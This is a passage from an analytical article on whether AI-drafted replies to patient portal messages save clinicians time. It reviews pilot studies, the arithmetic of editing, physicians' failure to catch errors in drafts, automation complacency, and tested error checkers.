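| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | Synthetic | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 19 seconds |
| Another clinician's reply | Synthetic (40 messages) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 14 seconds |

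The speeds are invented, and other values would change the last column but not the order of the rows. Reading takes up most of the time in every row, and checking a sentence takes longer than skimming it. If the clinician took 10 seconds to read each sentence and compare it with the chart, Claude's drafts would save time only for someone who needed more than 54 seconds to write a sentence.

The calculation somewhat understates the drafts' value. A clinician can abandon a poor draft after the first line, which limits the time lost. The drafts' precision is also probably higher than the study's figure, because edit-F1 tends to overstate deletions.

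Burdick's estimates fit this arithmetic fairly well. He told Dartmouth that a physician who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time than on writing from scratch, and guessed that drafts would save substantial time only if physicians edited less than 30%. At the speeds above, a draft with 75% unwanted text breaks even if the physician takes 15 seconds to write a sentence, so slightly slower reading would wipe out the gain. A draft with 30% unwanted text breaks even at about 5 seconds, so almost anyone would save time with it.

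He also said that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth does not name the drafting tool they used, and the paper describes the hospital network as not an early adopter of such tools. At a 25% saving, a clinician would have to spend four hours a day on messages to save one hour, and eight to save two. Burdick's evening sessions of up to three and a half hours would shrink by less than an hour.

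### Working time and waiting time in real clinics

Hospitals can measure time directly because their records software logs when a clinician opens a message and when the reply goes out. Working time is how long the clinician spends on the message. Turnaround time is how long the patient waits for a reply, and it can fall even if working time doesn't.

The first measurements came from pilots in 2023. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied 122 primary care physicians at the University of California San Diego. From June 16 to July 12, 52 volunteers had access to AI drafts and 70 other physicians did not, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies.

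UC San Diego's *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication* describes the study as the first randomized prospective evaluation of AI-drafted messages. But the physicians who received the tool had volunteered, so they may have differed from the comparison group from the start. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the physicians tended to keep a draft's pleasantries and make substantive changes to the rest. That would explain why drafts made replies longer without making them quicker to write.

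*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot in primary care and gastroenterology at Stanford. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent reading, writing and replying did not change. But among the 73 of 162 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average task-load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 and the work-exhaustion score from 1.95 to 1.62, according to Physician's Weekly. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may tire people less than writing does. Clinicians who liked the tool may also have been more likely to complete the second survey.

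Low use could hide a real saving. If a draft cut the time for a reply by a quarter but clinicians used only one draft in five, their average time per reply would fall by 5%, which a short pilot could easily miss. However, clinicians saved little even where they used drafts much more often. At the hospital where they started from the draft in 58% of cases, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that those who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent less time composing but took longer between opening the message and acting on it. Their total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

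The New York study estimated that reviewing a draft as well as the patient's message took 135% longer than reading the message alone, according to TechTarget. Even so, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that drafts shortened turnaround by 6.8%, although staff needed slightly more steps in the inbox. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single style of draft will leave one group or the other with some editing to do.

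In a much larger study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center analysed 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the tool's introduction was associated with 8.6% longer turnaround overall, but that turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. The headline *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) therefore fits only the replies that clinicians wrote with the tool.

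The 29.5% may overstate what the drafts achieved, because clinicians probably use drafts mostly for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. The overall slowdown is also hard to interpret, because a growing number of messages could lengthen turnaround even if the tool had no effect.

After-hours work did not change significantly overall at Columbia, but the effect varied by message. When patients asked about test results during the day, clinicians who used drafts sent a smaller share of their replies after hours, a drop of 3.7 percentage points. Draft use raised that share by 4.5 points when patients wrote outside office hours, perhaps because clinicians are more tempted to answer from home when a draft is ready. These results changed when the researchers defined working hours differently, so they are less reliable than the turnaround figures.

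Guo and colleagues also found that objective time savings were inconsistent across studies, though many clinicians felt that drafts reduced their burden. Seegmiller and colleagues cite the review by Hu and colleagues, among others, as evidence that the savings so far have been minimal. The most recent records described here, from Columbia, end in May 2025, and newer models may write shorter or more accurate drafts.

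### Routine messages and clinical ones

An average over a whole inbox combines messages that need very different amounts of thought. Poursoltan and colleagues examined how physicians edited AI-generated messages and how long the edits took. Xi (2026) reports in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* that messages interpreting clinical information took the most time each. Changes to scheduling details took the most time in total because physicians made them so often.

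For example, 100 scheduling corrections at 30 seconds each take 50 minutes, while 10 clinical corrections at 2 minutes each take 20 minutes. A hospital that mainly wanted to save time would improve the scheduling drafts first, perhaps by giving the drafting software access to the clinic's calendar. If it were more worried about unnecessary tests and drugs, it would start with the clinical drafts, even if improving them saved less time.

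Drafts for routine messages should be easier to check, because a clinician can compare a date or a refill with the record. But limiting drafts to certain kinds of messages may not save time. The San Diego pilot covered refills, test results, paperwork and general questions, and physicians still spent as long replying. Test results can need as much interpretation as symptoms, so these categories do not separate easy messages from hard ones very well.

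The best evidence of less editing for clinical messages is clinicians' impressions of the Mayo Clinic's drafts in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*. The clinicians did not edit the drafts in their daily work, and the researchers leave the effect on workload to future studies.

AI drafts may not save time even when they need few edits. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) tested AI drafts of reports on patients with chronic diseases. Three physicians reviewed 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the text, far below Burdick's 30% threshold. They rated the drafts' quality at 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as their usual work, and reported no significant time saving. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' responsibility for the final text, which meant they had to verify all of it, including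 the parts that were correct.

The break-even formula gives the same result. When almost the whole draft is usable, deletions hardly matter, and the draft saves time only if checking a sentence is faster than writing it. That is likely for an appointment reminder but less certain for a statement about a drug interaction, which the physician may have to look up. The study was small and concerned reports, not messages, but portal replies involve the same responsibility.

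### Errors that physicians leave in

A clinician can save time by reading drafts less carefully, but may then miss more errors. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch them in a simulated exercise, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts, four of which contained a serious error:

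- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Only one of the 20 physicians caught all four errors, and at least 13 missed each one. Five noticed the error in the reply about the child. Between 7 and 9 physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, so for each error, at least 4 edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to monitor safety could therefore be misled, because an edited draft has not necessarily been checked.

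Nineteen of the physicians nevertheless found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 said it reduced their mental workload and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful.

This effect, called automation complacency, could grow as models improve, because people pay less attention when errors are rare. Better drafts can still be safer overall. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and clinicians miss 70% of these errors, so 14% of replies go out with an error. If a better model makes errors in only 5% of drafts, but complacent clinicians miss 90% of them, 4.5% of replies go out with an error. The clinicians' review would then contribute very little to safety.

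The exercise used fictitious patients, and a physician may take more care with a real one. The published figures also do not show how many physicians would have overlooked the signs of ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. None of the four errors clearly involved overtreatment, and in the two most dangerous drafts the AI had failed to recognise an emergency. A physician may notice an unnecessary scan more easily than a missing warning, because the scan is written in the draft. The miss rates therefore cannot simply be applied to unnecessary care.

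### Errors in real drafts

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a Stanford study, examines drafts from daily practice. The researchers assembled 146,681 cases from three months of portal traffic in 11 specialties. Each case contained a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. Physicians and researchers wrote a first list of error types. A language model then applied it to 1,000 cases and proposed additions, which a physician reviewed. The final list has 59 error types in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, bias and stigmatization, accessibility, and privacy and security.

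One physician used the list to check 100 drafts and found errors in 57 of them. In 54, at least one error concerned clinical reasoning. This category of error includes recommendations that did not fit the clinic's workflow, so the count does not mean that half of the drafts contained dangerous advice.

The researchers picked half of the 100 drafts from those an automated checker had flagged, so the 57% is not the error rate for drafts in general. At least 7 of the 57 faulty drafts must have come from the 50 that the checker had passed. The checker flagged about a fifth of drafts in a larger sample, and weighting the two halves accordingly gives an overall error rate of at least about 30%, by this one physician's judgement.

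The researchers had the clinicians' final replies but counted errors in the drafts, so these figures do not show how many errors reached patients. Clinicians may have rejected some faulty drafts and corrected others.

### Wrong advice with convincing support

Physicians may recognise weak advice but accept wrong advice that looks well founded. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which produced 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

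Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
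| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support its answer, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer. When a source did seem to support the AI's answer, they abandoned the correct one in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers appeared to have support, so physicians may have switched more often because those questions were harder.

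Unlike these answers, portal drafts do not usually cite sources. But a draft can still gain credibility, for instance by correctly mentioning the patient's diagnosis and medicines before it recommends an unnecessary test. The dermatologists also had the advantage of having already committed to an answer. A clinician who sees the draft first may never form an independent opinion to defend.

### From overtreatment in a draft to overtreatment of a patient

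A draft that recommends unnecessary treatment does no harm if the clinician removes the recommendation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts recommend a test or drug that the patient does not need. If clinicians use 20% of the drafts, as at Stanford, about 10 of those recommendations will be in the drafts they use. If they then miss 65% of them, the lowest miss rate in the exercise by Biro and colleagues, 6 or 7 will reach a patient. If clinicians used 58% of the drafts and missed the same share, about 19 would.

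These figures are illustrative, and the true number would be lower if clinicians tended to avoid faulty drafts. Prescription drugs and most tests also require a separate order, which gives the clinician a chance to reconsider. Advice to take an over-the-counter medicine has no such check, since the patient can act on it as soon as the message arrives.

The example also shows why low use of the drafts in the early pilots protects patients only temporarily. If drafts improve enough for clinicians to use most of them, any remaining tendency to recommend too much care will affect more patients.

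### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The Stanford team built an automated checker to catch errors before the clinician sees the draft. It retrieves up to five similar messages that the same physician or department has answered, and a language model uses those replies as context when it looks for errors. The physician who reviewed the 100 drafts had marked 102 errors. The checker found 59 of them with the past replies and 30 without them.

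It also reported 75 errors that the physician had not marked, so more than half of its warnings would have been false alarms by that standard. Every false alarm takes time to read, and people who see many of them learn to ignore warnings. The researchers tested the checker on stored messages, so it is still unknown whether clinicians would catch more errors with it.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, and telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

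The dermatology study found that showing sources helped physicians correct their own mistakes but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer before seeing the AI's advice, so they could not test whether answering first protects against bad advice. For portal messages, answering first would use up much of the time a draft is supposed to save. A clinician could instead note just the main decision, such as "no antibiotic, see in clinic", before opening the draft.

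The New York researchers recommend using drafts more selectively. If the software didn't draft replies to messages that need none, clinicians would have less to read and could give more attention to the drafts that need checking.
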